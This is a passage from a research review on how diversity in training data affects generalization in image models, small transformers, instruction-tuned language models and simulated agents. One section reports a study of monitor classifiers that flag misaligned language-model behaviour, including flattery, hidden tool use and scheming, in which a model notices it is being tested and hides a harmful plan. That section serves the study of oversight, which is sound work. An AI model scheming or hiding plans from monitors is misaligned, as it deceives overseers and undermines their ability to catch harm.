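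More images of the same combinations did much less. With three values per concept and k = 1, increasing the number of training images fourfold still left accuracy on unseen combinations 60 to 80% lower than on seen ones. But extra images were almost certain not to help in this test. When k = 1, every red object might be a square and every blue one a circle, so colour predicts shape perfectly, just as position did for the stars and moons. Extra images also did not help in a test on photographs of real objects, which is more convincing because each colour appeared with two of the three shapes.

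Partial coverage can even push a network towards the wrong answer. When a network was trained on three digits in two colours each, its accuracy at identifying the digit fell by around 78% on unseen combinations of digit and colour, from nearly 100% to below the 33% expected from guessing. The network had seen each colour with two of the three digits, and the right answer in the test was always the third. This resembles the shortcut that Kempf and colleagues found with sketches.

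Filling in more of the grid improved accuracy on unseen combinations, but so did adding new colours and shapes while k stayed the same, even though the network then saw a smaller share of the grid. The 75% figure is therefore not a general threshold.

### What the network learns as variety grows

Uselis and colleagues also examined whether the features the network computes from each picture are additive, meaning that the features of a red square equal a list of numbers for "red" plus a list for "square".

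For example, suppose the features are just two numbers, with red = (3, 0), blue = (1, 0), square = (0, 2) and circle = (0, 5). A red square is then (3, 2), a blue square (1, 2) and a blue circle (1, 5). The features of a red circle follow from these three:

red circle = red square − blue square + blue circle = (3, 2) − (1, 2) + (1, 5) = (3, 5).

A classifier trained on the three seen combinations would learn to answer "red" when the first number is above 2, and it would label red circles correctly. A network could instead give red circles the features (1.5, 6). The same classifier would then label them blue, although a new classifier with its boundary at 1.25 would label all four combinations correctly. The features contain the colour, but not in a form that a classifier can use without being trained on red circles.

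As the share of the grid seen in training increased, the features went through three phases:

- Below about 10%, the features were mostly shortcuts. Even a new classifier trained on every combination could not reliably read both concepts from them, and accuracy on unseen combinations was at chance.
- Between about 25% and 75%, a new classifier could read both concepts almost perfectly, but the network itself scored only 60 to 80% on unseen combinations. This resembles the red circle at (1.5, 6).
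- Above about 75%, the features became strongly additive, and the directions for one concept were nearly at right angles to those for the other.

The boundaries are approximate. Additivity and accuracy on unseen combinations rose together, which suggests that the additive form allows the network to handle those combinations. The experiment cannot confirm this because it didn't change the form of the features while keeping the training data the same.

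### Filling in the grid from half of it

If the features are perfectly additive, a classifier needs far less than 75% of the grid. Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value can suffice. On a 4 × 4 grid, their proof uses this pattern:

| | Square | Circle | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | seen | seen | | |
| Blue | | seen | seen | |
| Green | | | seen | seen |
| Yellow | seen | | | seen |

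A red triangle is a red circle minus a blue circle plus a blue triangle, all of which the classifier has seen. The same kind of sum gives the other seven empty cells. For example, a yellow circle is a yellow square minus a red square plus a red circle.

Besides having enough combinations per value, the seen cells must be linked through shared colours and shapes. Suppose red and blue appear only as squares and circles, while green and yellow appear only as triangles and stars. Each value has two combinations, but no sum of seen cells gives a red triangle. One could add any amount to the codes for red and blue and subtract it from those for square and circle without changing any seen cell. The red triangle would change, so the training data cannot determine its features. The published statement of the result omits this condition, but the staircase pattern in the proof satisfies it.

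The proof also treats the eight seen cells as eight independent equations, but one is redundant. The red square, blue circle, green triangle and yellow star have the same total as the other four seen cells, since each group contains every colour and shape once. The conclusion still holds, because seven linked cells are enough to determine every combination. The only thing they leave open is a fixed amount that can be moved from every colour to every shape without changing any combination.

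In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) reached the same count from a different assumption. In their model, the log-probability of an image given its attributes is a sum of one term per attribute, plus a constant for each combination. Three corners of a rectangle in the grid then determine the fourth, so 2d − 1 well-chosen combinations, such as the first row and first column, determine a whole d × d grid. They also prove that, under their assumptions, a learner cannot extrapolate to combinations that cannot be derived this way.

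These results assume an additive structure that already extends to the unseen combinations. They don't imply that training a network on two combinations per value will produce such a structure. In the experiments, that required training on most of the grid.

Researchers can also build the additive form into the learner. Mahajan and colleagues trained such a classifier to predict both attributes, then corrected its scores for the combinations missing from training. They tested it on the dataset that places birds against land and water, leaving out one of the four combinations at a time. Accuracy on the combination each method handled worst averaged 43.0% with ordinary training and 78.7% with their method. Both methods used the same training combinations, so the benefit of variety depends partly on how the learner uses it. Their method needs a label for the background as well as the bird. On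 a dataset with up to 360 combinations, the gain was smaller and less certain, from 35.3% to 40.3%.

### How additive CLIP and DINOv2 are

Large models might already have additive features because of their varied training. Uselis and colleagues tested this in CLIP and DINOv2, an image model trained without captions or labels. They kept each model's features fixed, estimated the code for each value from two combinations, and used the codes to classify the rest of the grid. Perfectly additive features should have given close to 100% accuracy.

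On every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% on at least one concept, but no model was close to perfect throughout. CLIP did best on colours, while DINOv2 did best on properties such as shape and size. For the rendered animals, every model identified the background more than 90% of the time.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh measured additivity more directly in a later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026). They calculated how much of the variation in a model's features is explained by the sum of the separate codes, on a scale where 1 means perfectly additive. CLIP, DINO and similar models scored between 0.4 and 0.6. A network with random, untrained weights scored between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the dataset, so part of the score does not come from training. They also trained simple classifiers on 10% of the combinations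 and tested them on others. Models with more additive features did better on the unseen combinations.

The proof behind the word "requires" in the title makes strong assumptions: each concept has two values, a linear classifier reads the features, and retraining on any other permitted set of combinations leaves the classifier's confidence unchanged for every image. Without the last condition, a model can classify images correctly even if its features aren't additive. In the earlier example, a red circle at (2.5, 6) is still on the correct side of the boundary at 2. Uselis and colleagues call the condition an idealization that may hold only approximately in practice. Their evidence therefore better supports a link between additive features and success on new combinations than the claim that success requires such features.

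### Cars from unseen angles

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) had earlier found the same effect of variety with more realistic pictures, in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*. Their networks had to name the model of a car and the angle it was pictured from. A network might be trained on pictures of a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side, then tested on a Thunderbird from the side.

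They rendered street scenes with five car models and five angle ranges, for 25 combinations. They reserved five combinations for the test, with each model and each angle range appearing once. The training set always had 3,400 images, so each combination had 340 when training included ten combinations and 170 when it included twenty. They ran similar experiments with 70,000 photographs of toy vehicles and 54,000 images of handwritten digits at different positions or sizes.

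In all of these datasets, training on more combinations substantially improved accuracy on unseen ones. Accuracy on the seen combinations fell somewhat, probably because each had fewer images and the task was harder. A developer who tested only on seen combinations would therefore have preferred the less varied training set.

The amount of data also mattered, up to a point. Madan and colleagues chose the size of each training set by adding images until accuracy on the unseen combinations stopped improving. Increasing the number of combinations then improved accuracy further without more images.

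Accuracy on unseen combinations might also rise because a larger set of training combinations is more likely to include angles close to the tested ones. To check this, the researchers started with the closest angles and added increasingly distant ones, and accuracy still rose. Networks trained on more combinations were also better at judging the angle of four car models not seen in training, and at recognizing familiar models from angles outside the training range. These gains are harder to attribute to close matches in the training data.

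Network design also mattered. Separate networks for the car model and the angle did much better on unseen combinations than one network for both, while the shared network did as well or slightly better on seen combinations. Size did not explain the advantage on unseen combinations, because the separate networks still did better when they had an eighth as many neurons as an enlarged shared network.

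Madan and colleagues attribute this to specialized neurons, which respond to one car model from any angle, or to one angle for any model. They score a neuron's specialization as the square root of the product of its selectivity and invariance. Suppose a neuron's average activity is 0.9 for Thunderbirds and 0.1 for other cars. Its selectivity is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. If its activity for Thunderbirds varies between 0.8 and 1.0 across angles, its invariance is 1 − (1.0 − 0.8) = 0.8, and its specialization score is √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.8. Both specialization scores and accuracy on unseen combinations rose with the number of training combinations and were higher in separate networks.

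The finding also bears on the colour-and-shape experiments, in which one network learned both concepts. Uselis and colleagues chose this design because it encourages the network to reuse features, which they expected to help. If Madan and colleagues are right, sharing a network made the task harder, and separate networks might need less than 75% of the grid.

### When the number of images mattered more

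Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They studied pre-training, which is training on a general dataset before fine-tuning on the task of interest, in this case identifying 182 animal species in photographs from wildlife cameras. They fine-tuned each model on about 130,000 photographs, then tested it on new photographs from the same cameras and from other cameras.

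Miller and colleagues found that models pre-trained on ImageNet lie on a higher accuracy line for this task than models trained only on the wildlife photographs. Ramanujan and colleagues then changed one property of the pre-training data at a time and checked whether the line moved. They used several architectures and measured performance with a score that weights rare and common species equally.

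| Change to the pre-training data | Kept the same | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer images, down to 25,000 | 1,000 classes | Lower, but clearly better than no pre-training |
| Only 5,000 images | 1,000 classes | About the same as no pre-training |
| Four times as many classes, with a quarter of the images in each | 60,000 or 300,000 images in total | None |
| 12 kinds of thing in each broad class instead of 4 | Number of images and labels | None |
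| Classes of objects instead of animals | About 600,000 images | Almost none |
| 1,000 labels merged into 232 | The images | Slightly lower |
| 1,000 labels merged into 5 | The images | Lower, but better than no pre-training |
| Computer-generated fractals instead of photographs | Number of images | Much lower, but better than no pre-training |

The 25,000 pre-training images that already helped amount to only about a fifth of the fine-tuning set. The comparison of objects with animals is the most surprising, since the task involves only animals. Pre-training on animals gave slightly higher scores overall than pre-training on objects, but it did not raise the accuracy line. Replacing ImageNet with iNaturalist, whose pictures show wild plants and animals, also made little difference.

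Ramanujan and colleagues conclude that the number of images is the main influence on robustness, followed by how finely the labels divide them. Two of their results limit this conclusion. Natural-looking images gave much more robustness than ten times as many fractals, so the kind of image matters, at least when the difference is extreme. CLIP models trained on up to 400 million images also fell on the same line as models pre-trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million, so the benefit of more images seems to level off, at least for this task.

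Changing the number of images also changed their variety somewhat. Cutting 25,000 images to 5,000 left five photographs per class instead of 25, which removed many individual animals, backgrounds and camera angles. Ramanujan and colleagues acknowledge that repeating a single image would not work as well as collecting different ones. In the colour-and-shape experiments, by contrast, an extra image could change details such as position but never added a new combination of colour and shape.

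### Why the results differ

Uselis, Madan and their colleagues report accuracy on unseen combinations, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues mainly report effective robustness. A change that improves accuracy equally at familiar and unfamiliar cameras can leave effective robustness unchanged. This may explain the slightly higher scores after pre-training on animals, but it doesn't explain why variety made so little difference in several other comparisons.

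A better explanation is that variety helps when it is variety in whatever changes between training and test. The colour-and-shape test changed the combinations, and the successful training sets contained more combinations. The wildlife test changed the cameras, and with them the scenery, lighting and viewpoint. Pre-training on twelve kinds of bird instead of four adds more plumage and beak shapes, but not necessarily more kinds of scenery. Adding images probably varied the scenery more than adding classes did.

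The studies also started with different amounts of variety. Uselis and colleagues increased coverage from less than a tenth of the grid to nearly all of it. Ramanujan and colleagues changed the number of classes by a factor of four and subclasses by a factor of three, in datasets that were already quite varied. They suggest that beyond a certain level, more diversity in pre-training adds little. The poor results with fractals fit this idea, though fractals differ from photographs in much more than variety.

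Fine-tuning may also hide differences in the original training data. Without fine-tuning, the CLIP models that Nguyen and colleagues trained on YFCC and LAION differed in robustness on some of the ImageNet shifts. After fine-tuning on the wildlife photographs, models trained on those two sources lay on the same line. The two comparisons used different tests, so fine-tuning is not the only possible explanation, but that explanation would fit the loss of robustness that Radford and colleagues saw when they fitted a classifier to ImageNet.

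Ramanujan and colleagues trained CLIP on 10, 50 and 100 million image-text pairs from LAION and tested it without fine-tuning on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch. Models trained on the three sizes had about the same effective robustness, and all were well above the line for ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The number of images therefore did not have the effect it had on the wildlife task. Random subsets of one source usually give this result. Adding images does not generally increase effective robustness, and neither does adding classes.

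Another experiment in the same paper shows that the answer depends heavily on the shift. The researchers pre-trained models on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on one DomainNet style and tested them on another. For most pairs of styles, pre-training did not change the accuracy line. It did help models fine-tuned on infographics and tested on sketches, but merging the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 232 removed the benefit. The same change had hardly mattered for wildlife. Increasing the number of pre-training images from 25,000 to 150,000 made little difference, though the full ImageNet was much better. Ramanujan and colleagues leave open which property of a shift makes pre-training useful.

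More recent work gives some support to the idea that the variety has to match the shift. In Kempf and colleagues' experiments, for example, only some of the added styles helped with sketches. In the 2025 experiments by Uselis and colleagues, varied pre-training did not remove the need for variety in the data for the task itself. They trained small classifiers on pre-trained models' fixed features to recognize the colours and shapes of abstract figures. When the share of combinations in this later training rose from 25% to 93%, accuracy on the unseen combinations rose from 64% to 84% with CLIP's features, and from 70% to 95% with those of a large DINO model.

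Ramanujan and colleagues varied only the pre-training data. They fine-tuned every model on photographs from the same set of cameras, so their results don't show what would have happened if the 130,000 photographs had come from more or fewer cameras. That comparison would test the explanation directly, because the wildlife test uses photographs from different cameras.

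## Language models and other sequence models

Researchers can rarely say exactly how varied a set of photographs is, because photographs differ in so many ways. Training small language models on artificial tasks avoids this problem, because researchers can invent the tasks and decide how many to include. A language model learns to predict the next item in a sequence, such as a word or a number. Most language models are transformers, networks that make each prediction by combining information from the earlier items.

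A trained language model can often pick up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, given "sea, mer; bread, pain; milk", the model may continue with "lait". But it may only have recognized a task it already knew, since its training text probably included plenty of French, so the example doesn't show that it can learn a new one. This is the coverage explanation applied to tasks instead of images.

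### Recalling a task or working it out

To tell these two possibilities apart, *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each task is a list w of eight hidden numbers. The input contains up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and y is w·x plus noise. The transformer has to predict each y from the matching x and the earlier pairs.

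The researchers fixed a set of M training tasks. Each training sequence used one of these tasks, chosen at random, with new values of x and new noise, so the researchers could add as much data as they liked without adding a task.

A model can make these predictions in two ways. It can recall the training tasks and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i, where p_i is proportional to exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / 2σ²).

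Here σ² is the variance of the noise. Or it can ignore the list of training tasks and fit w to the examples, a method called ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Suppose that w is a single number, σ² is 0.25, and training included only "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5". In the examples given, an input of 1 produces 3 and an input of 2 produces 6. The squared errors are 5 for the first task and 20 for the second, so recall puts nearly all its weight on "multiply by 2" and predicts 8 for an input of 4. Ridge regression estimates a multiplier of 15/5.25, or about 2.86, and predicts 11.4. The right answer is 12, and ridge regression falls slightly short because it allows for noise.

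Recall gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so a model that fully minimized its training error would use it. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched recall and performed poorly on new tasks. With more training tasks it moved towards ridge regression, and with enough it solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression does.

Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more sequences per task made the model rely more on recall and perform worse on new tasks. Above the threshold, the same change brought the model closer to ridge regression. This is unusually direct evidence for the diversity claim, because whether extra data helped or hurt depended on the number of tasks.

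Recall, applied to the same 32,768 training tasks, did much worse on new tasks than the transformer did, so the result can't be explained by coverage, with every new task lying close to a known one. When the researchers increased the length of w from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time, whereas the number of tasks needed to fill the space grows exponentially with the length. The transformer had therefore learned a method that works between and beyond the training tasks. The new tasks were still of a familiar kind, since all were linear regressions drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks.

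The threshold also depended on the size of the model. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold, probably because a larger model can memorize more tasks before it needs a general method. Widening the larger transformer did not change its threshold. Penalizing large weights during training lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate.

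### When longer training brings memorization back

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same change from recall to a general method in three settings: linear regression, classification, and estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. They also reproduced a reversal in which a model trained on an intermediate number of tasks first learned the general method and then, as training continued, went back to recall.

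They explain both effects by a trade-off between fit and complexity. Recall fits the training data better, but it has to store every task, so it becomes more complex as tasks are added, while the general method does not. The simpler method predominates early in training, but the advantage of a closer fit grows with each example and can eventually outweigh the extra complexity. A mathematical version of this account predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without using their weights. The time before the model returned to recall increased more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

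It is less clear whether enough variety prevents models from returning to recall or only delays it. When Raventós and colleagues trained small models four times as long, the threshold did not move. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesizes a critical level of diversity above which a model never switches to memorization, and estimates it partly from how quickly the time to memorization grows as diversity increases. However, a finite training run can't rule out the model switching to memorization later.

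### Tasks from part of a sphere

The number of training tasks is only one measure of variety, because a thousand tasks can be nearly identical or very different. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how widely the training tasks were spread. They again used linear regression, with a vector w of ten hidden numbers for each task, but gave every w a length of 1. Each task is then a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks all came from a cap around one pole of the sphere. The cap's size is given by the angle from the pole to its edge, so a 90-degree cap covers half the sphere and a 180-degree cap covers all of it.

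The researchers trained models on caps from 15 to 180 degrees, in 15-degree steps, and tested each on narrow bands all over the sphere. With caps smaller than about 120 degrees, the models did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With caps of about 120 degrees or more, the error was low everywhere, even near the opposite pole, where the test tasks were at least 55 degrees from any training task. Noise in the examples moved the transition to about 135 degrees.

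This goes further than the experiment of Raventós and colleagues because the test tasks came from a region excluded from training, though that region was small. A 120-degree cap covers 75% of a sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. The transition stayed near 120 degrees at every dimension tested, so it does not correspond to a fixed share of the possible tasks.

Models trained on smaller caps also generalized a little. With caps of 45 degrees or more, they did better near the opposite pole than the predictor that is optimal for the training cap, which is limited to values of w inside that cap. When the input contained only a few examples, models trained on small caps were also more accurate inside their cap than ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line. If a model will only be used on a narrow range of tasks, training it on a wider range can make it less accurate.

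Goddard and colleagues then varied both the number of tasks and their spread in 480 models, each trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Models trained on too few tasks failed on all new ones. Models trained on many tasks from a small cap solved new tasks inside the cap but not outside it, while those trained on many tasks from a large cap solved new tasks everywhere. Adding similar tasks can therefore make a model good at new tasks of the same kind without preparing it for less similar ones.

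In this experiment, even the widest training covered only linear tasks. The transition also appeared in separate experiments with classification and with simple non-linear functions, at angles between about 60 and 135 degrees. Goddard and colleagues point to other studies in which transformers trained on varied tasks still failed on different kinds of shift, such as when the relation between x and y took a new form.

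### What depth changes

The transition was near 120 degrees for transformers with two, three and ten layers. This suggests that, within this range of depths, the spread of the tasks matters more than depth for generalizing beyond the cap. All three networks were transformers, so the comparison gives little evidence about other architectures.

*Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) found that architecture mattered more in a harder task. The model sees pairs (x, y) that follow y = βx + u, where β is the same for every pair in the input and u is noise that differs from pair to pair. It then has to predict what y would have been in one of those pairs if x had been different. For example, if β is 2 and the pair is (3, 7), then u must be 1, so changing x to 5 would have made y equal to 11. The model must work out β from all the pairs and u from the one being changed.

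More varied training data lowered the error, both on familiar kinds of data and in a simple out-of-distribution test. The network's design also affected the results. A transformer without attention, the mechanism that lets it combine different parts of its input, did not learn the task. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one item at a time, could do the task without attention, but the full transformer had the lowest error. Deeper networks generally had lower errors when the number of attention units was fixed at eight and they were arranged in one, two, four or eight layers.

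These results are compatible, because variety can help a network find the right method only if the network is able to compute the answer. Linear regression may be easy enough for two layers to compute.

### Training on many made-up grammars

A harder task involves words and rules. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain systematicity, an important feature of human thought. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", but an ordinary neural network isn't guaranteed to. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tried to answer this challenge by changing how they trained a standard transformer.

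The network was trained on 100,000 episodes, each with a made-up grammar. Four words in each grammar stand for colours and three are functions. In the test grammar, "dax" means red, "lug" means blue, "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, and "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it. "Dax fep" therefore gives red, red, red, and "dax kiki lug" gives blue, red. Each episode supplies 14 worked examples, and the network has to produce the output for new strings. Because the grammar changes from episode to episode, the network can't rely on a memorized meaning of "dax" and has to infer it from the examples.

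Lake and Baroni gave the test grammar to 25 people, who produced exactly the right output 80.7% of the time. The network did so 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled its answers according to the probabilities it assigned them. The network from the best training run got every answer right when it always gave its most probable answer.

The network also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, such as translating each word into one colour. This part of the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had replaced some of the right answers in training with typical human errors, at roughly the rate they had seen in people.

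The benefit of the training itself is clearer on SCAN, a benchmark in which a model turns commands such as "walk twice" into actions. In one version, "jump" appears in training only on its own, and the test uses it in longer commands. A transformer had an error rate of 99% after ordinary training and 0.2% after training with constantly changing word meanings. But the same method had an error rate of 100% when the test required longer outputs than those in training. It also failed on three kinds of new sentence structure in another benchmark. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the questions in it are new.

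### What never varied in the grammars

Later critics showed that this resemblance has to be close. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) reported several examples on which the trained network failed. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the network more broadly on 100 random strings from Lake and Baroni's test grammar, trying every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of the strings and always wrong on 25. On one string, its accuracy was 62% when the word it had seen only in isolation meant green and 16% when that word meant yellow, although the colour should make no difference.

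Goodale and Mascarenhas also varied the number of repetitions in the function that repeats a colour three times. The training grammars had included functions with outputs of two to eight colours, and the network could learn to repeat a colour anywhere from two to eight times, though less reliably for longer outputs. It could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times. When they trained a new network without any functions with four-colour outputs, it could not reliably repeat a colour four times, even though it had trained on outputs of three and five colours. A network that had learned the general concept of repetition should have been able to do this easily.

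In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) found that 178 of the 200 grammars in the validation set used a combination of rule forms that had already appeared together in training. Only one contained a rule form absent from training. High accuracy on this set therefore mostly shows that the network can attach new words to familiar rules.

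Willkomm and colleagues then tested two kinds of novelty separately. When a rule paired two familiar halves for the first time, their transformer scored 95%, against 96% for comparable familiar rules. When a rule changed something that was the same in every training grammar, such as the position of the function word, accuracy was usually below 50%. In training, for instance, each colour word had always stood for exactly one colour. The researchers then gave the network examples in which "dax" had to mean blue followed by yellow. The network reproduced all of those examples correctly, but gave a single colour for "dax" alone.

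This fits the earlier findings on images, where variety in training helped most when it covered whatever changed at the test. The training grammars varied in their words, colours and combinations of rules, and the network handled changes in those but treated everything else as fixed.

One failure is harder to explain this way because everything in it was familiar. Willkomm and colleagues showed the transformer two rules, one that reversed its arguments and one that kept them in order, along with examples that combined the rules. They then tested it on strings that applied the reversing rule, the order-keeping rule and the reversing rule again. When the two parts of the problem came as separate questions, the transformer answered both correctly 98.8% of the time, but it never got the whole string right. Its answers mostly matched what it would have given if all three rules had been the reversing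 one. Training on 100,000 episodes had not produced a method for combining rules that worked even at this length.

The results on the tests of unfamiliar rule forms and chained rules count against the claim that the network had learned general rules. They don't show how the network compares with people, because nobody knows how well people would do on those tests.

### Varied instructions at a fixed number of examples

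Developers who fine-tune a large language model to follow instructions face a similar choice. They can collect many examples of a few kinds of instruction or a few examples each of many kinds. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, first studied a simple version of the problem. They trained a small transformer to follow instructions to replace one piece of text with another, so that "replace iss with art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". They varied the number of different instructions but kept the training set at a million examples.

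Models trained on fewer than 300 instructions failed on new ones, however many examples they had of each, while models trained on more than 1,000 succeeded. As in the regression experiments, the number of distinct tasks determined whether a general method appeared. Spreading examples unevenly across instructions worked almost as well as spreading them evenly if there were at least 10,000 instructions. With only 1,000, a very uneven spread left too many instructions with hardly any examples.

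The kind of instruction mattered as well. In another experiment, the text to be replaced always had a special structure, such as characters repeated many times in a row. Models trained on one tightly restricted family of these instructions did not generalize to less restricted text. Mixing several families helped if there were enough instructions, but never with 500 or fewer. Training on many similar instructions did not make up for a lack of different kinds, which agrees with what Goddard and colleagues found for tasks from a small cap.

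Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a 6.7-billion-parameter language model for programming. They replaced some of its programming examples with general instructions and tested it on programming problems. The scores below are averages over four versions of two benchmarks.

| Programming examples | General examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 64.2% |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | 67.1% |
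| 15,000 | 5,000 | 64.5% |
| 75,000 | 0 | 66.4% |
| 72,500 | 2,500 | 68.4% |

A small share of general instructions helped about as much as nearly four times as many programming examples, but a larger share removed the benefit. The differences are only two or three points, so the exact best mixture is uncertain. A second programming model improved by a similar amount. Every test used new programming problems, so these gains do not show that the model improved at kinds of task it had never trained on.

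For general-purpose models, the apparent advantage of variety was larger but depended heavily on the tests. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on different mixtures of examples. The model averaged 41.7 after training on 80,000 examples, mainly of mathematics, programming and logical reasoning. It averaged 44.9 after training on only 20,000 examples when half of them were more general instructions. Most of that lead came from tests of whether a model follows detailed instructions. Without those tests, the larger, narrower set gave the higher average, 51.6 compared with 49.0. The general instructions probably resembled the instruction-following tests more closely than the mathematics problems did, so coverage of the tested skills could explain much of the gain.

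Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, made a cleaner comparison in one respect by having a single model write all the responses, so that varied examples would not also be better or worse written. They built sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples with different amounts of variety and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each. Another language model compared each resulting model's answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples, on a scale where 50 means equally good.

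With 10,000 examples, going from the least to the most varied topics raised the score by about 2.4 points. When instructions were sorted by finer tags, which covered topic and other features such as intent, the gain was about 4.9 points. More varied wording in the instructions lowered the score by about 5.5 points. With 30,000 examples, all three effects were smaller.

The variety of words in the responses had the largest effect, which grew from about 5 points to 10 as the set got larger. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because training adjusts the model to predict the responses, not the instructions. Larger sets usually gave better results, though some small sets with varied responses beat larger, less varied ones. The tests were general requests like those users make, so the scores combine familiar and unfamiliar kinds of task.

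### Classifiers that look for misaligned behaviour

Developers often use a second model to read a language model's conversations and flag unsafe ones. They can train this classifier on known kinds of misbehaviour, but they also need it to catch kinds that nobody has seen yet. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether more varied training data would help.

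They used seven kinds of failure that their basic training set left out, including extreme flattery, insecure code, using software tools without telling the user, and scheming, in which a model notices that it is being tested and hides a harmful plan. They first added one kind at a time to the training data of a classifier based on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Training on one kind sometimes helped the classifier catch another, but often because the two were similar. For example, training on one form of deception about software tools helped it catch another form.

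Feng and colleagues compared two ways of using the same data to separate the effect of varied training from the effect of similarity between training and test failures. For each kind of failure, they trained one classifier on the other six kinds together. They also used six classifiers, each trained on just one of those kinds, and counted a failure as caught if any of them flagged it. Both methods can benefit when a training kind resembles the one being tested, but only the combined classifier can learn from seeing all six together.

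The combined classifier did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but the two methods caught similar numbers of most other kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues conclude that varied data can help with some unforeseen failures but that developers should not rely on it alone.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the combined classifier, which has a small advantage even when the results are equal. The researchers set every classifier to flag about 1% of safe conversations by mistake, so six acting together could wrongly flag up to 6%. Seven kinds of failure is also very little variety compared with the hundreds or thousands of tasks the small transformers needed before they began to generalize. A much wider collection might work more reliably, but developers would first have to find or invent that many ways for a model to misbehave.

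## Agents trained in simulated worlds

Variety is easier to produce in a simulated world, because a program can generate new rooms, levels and games faster than people could invent them. An agent is a model that acts in such a world, for example by moving or picking things up, and then sees the result. It usually learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and the rewarded ones become more likely. As it moves, it sees each object from many positions, while a collection of single photographs may not show those different views.

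### Learning the word "not"

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained agents to follow written instructions in a virtual 3D room. In one experiment, an agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When told to lift the others, it did so with near-perfect accuracy. In another, agents learned to lift every object but practised placing only about 20 of them on a bed or a tray. They then placed ten others correctly more than 90% of the time. Hill and colleagues point out that the movements needed to lift an object in this simulation hardly depend on its shape, which makes the skill easier to transfer to new objects than it would be in a real room.

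Negation was harder. The agents learned positive instructions, such as "find a box", for every object, but learned negative ones, such as "find something that is not a box", for only some. The test used negative instructions for eight objects that the agents had seen only in positive ones.

| Objects negated in training | Accuracy on training instructions | Accuracy on new negative instructions |
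|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

The room held two objects, so guessing would score about 50%. After training on six objects, the agent scored below that, which means it usually went to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five objects, which would not help with a new word. After training on 100 objects, it had learned something closer to a general rule. As in the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the number of different tasks affected whether training produced a general method.

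The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the kind of object changed along with the number. The 100 objects were mostly different from the 40 and included far more furniture. Even the best agent got about a fifth of the new instructions wrong.

### Richer views of the same objects

Hill and colleagues then kept the number of objects fixed at ten and changed how the agent saw them. The agent practised placing three of the objects on a bed, practised only lifting the other seven, and then had to place those seven. The researchers trained five agents for each kind of view.

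| View | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| Flat grid, whole room seen from above | 99% | 40% |
| Flat grid, view centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| 3D room, seen in first person | 99% | 63% |

Centring the view made the training task harder but accounted for most of the advantage of the 3D room. The fixed overhead view was significantly worse than either the centred view or the 3D room. The sizes of the gains are uncertain because the five agents' results had a standard deviation of 14 points in both grid versions.

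The researchers tested whether the centred view helped by hiding part of the room, which required the agents to remember what they could not see. Accuracy was still 64% when they enlarged the view to always show the whole room, so they concluded that a stable frame of reference made the difference. A bed two squares to the agent's left always appears in the same place in a centred view but can appear in many places in the overhead view. This gain therefore came partly from removing irrelevant variation. A convolutional architecture would have helped with the stars and moons for much the same reason.

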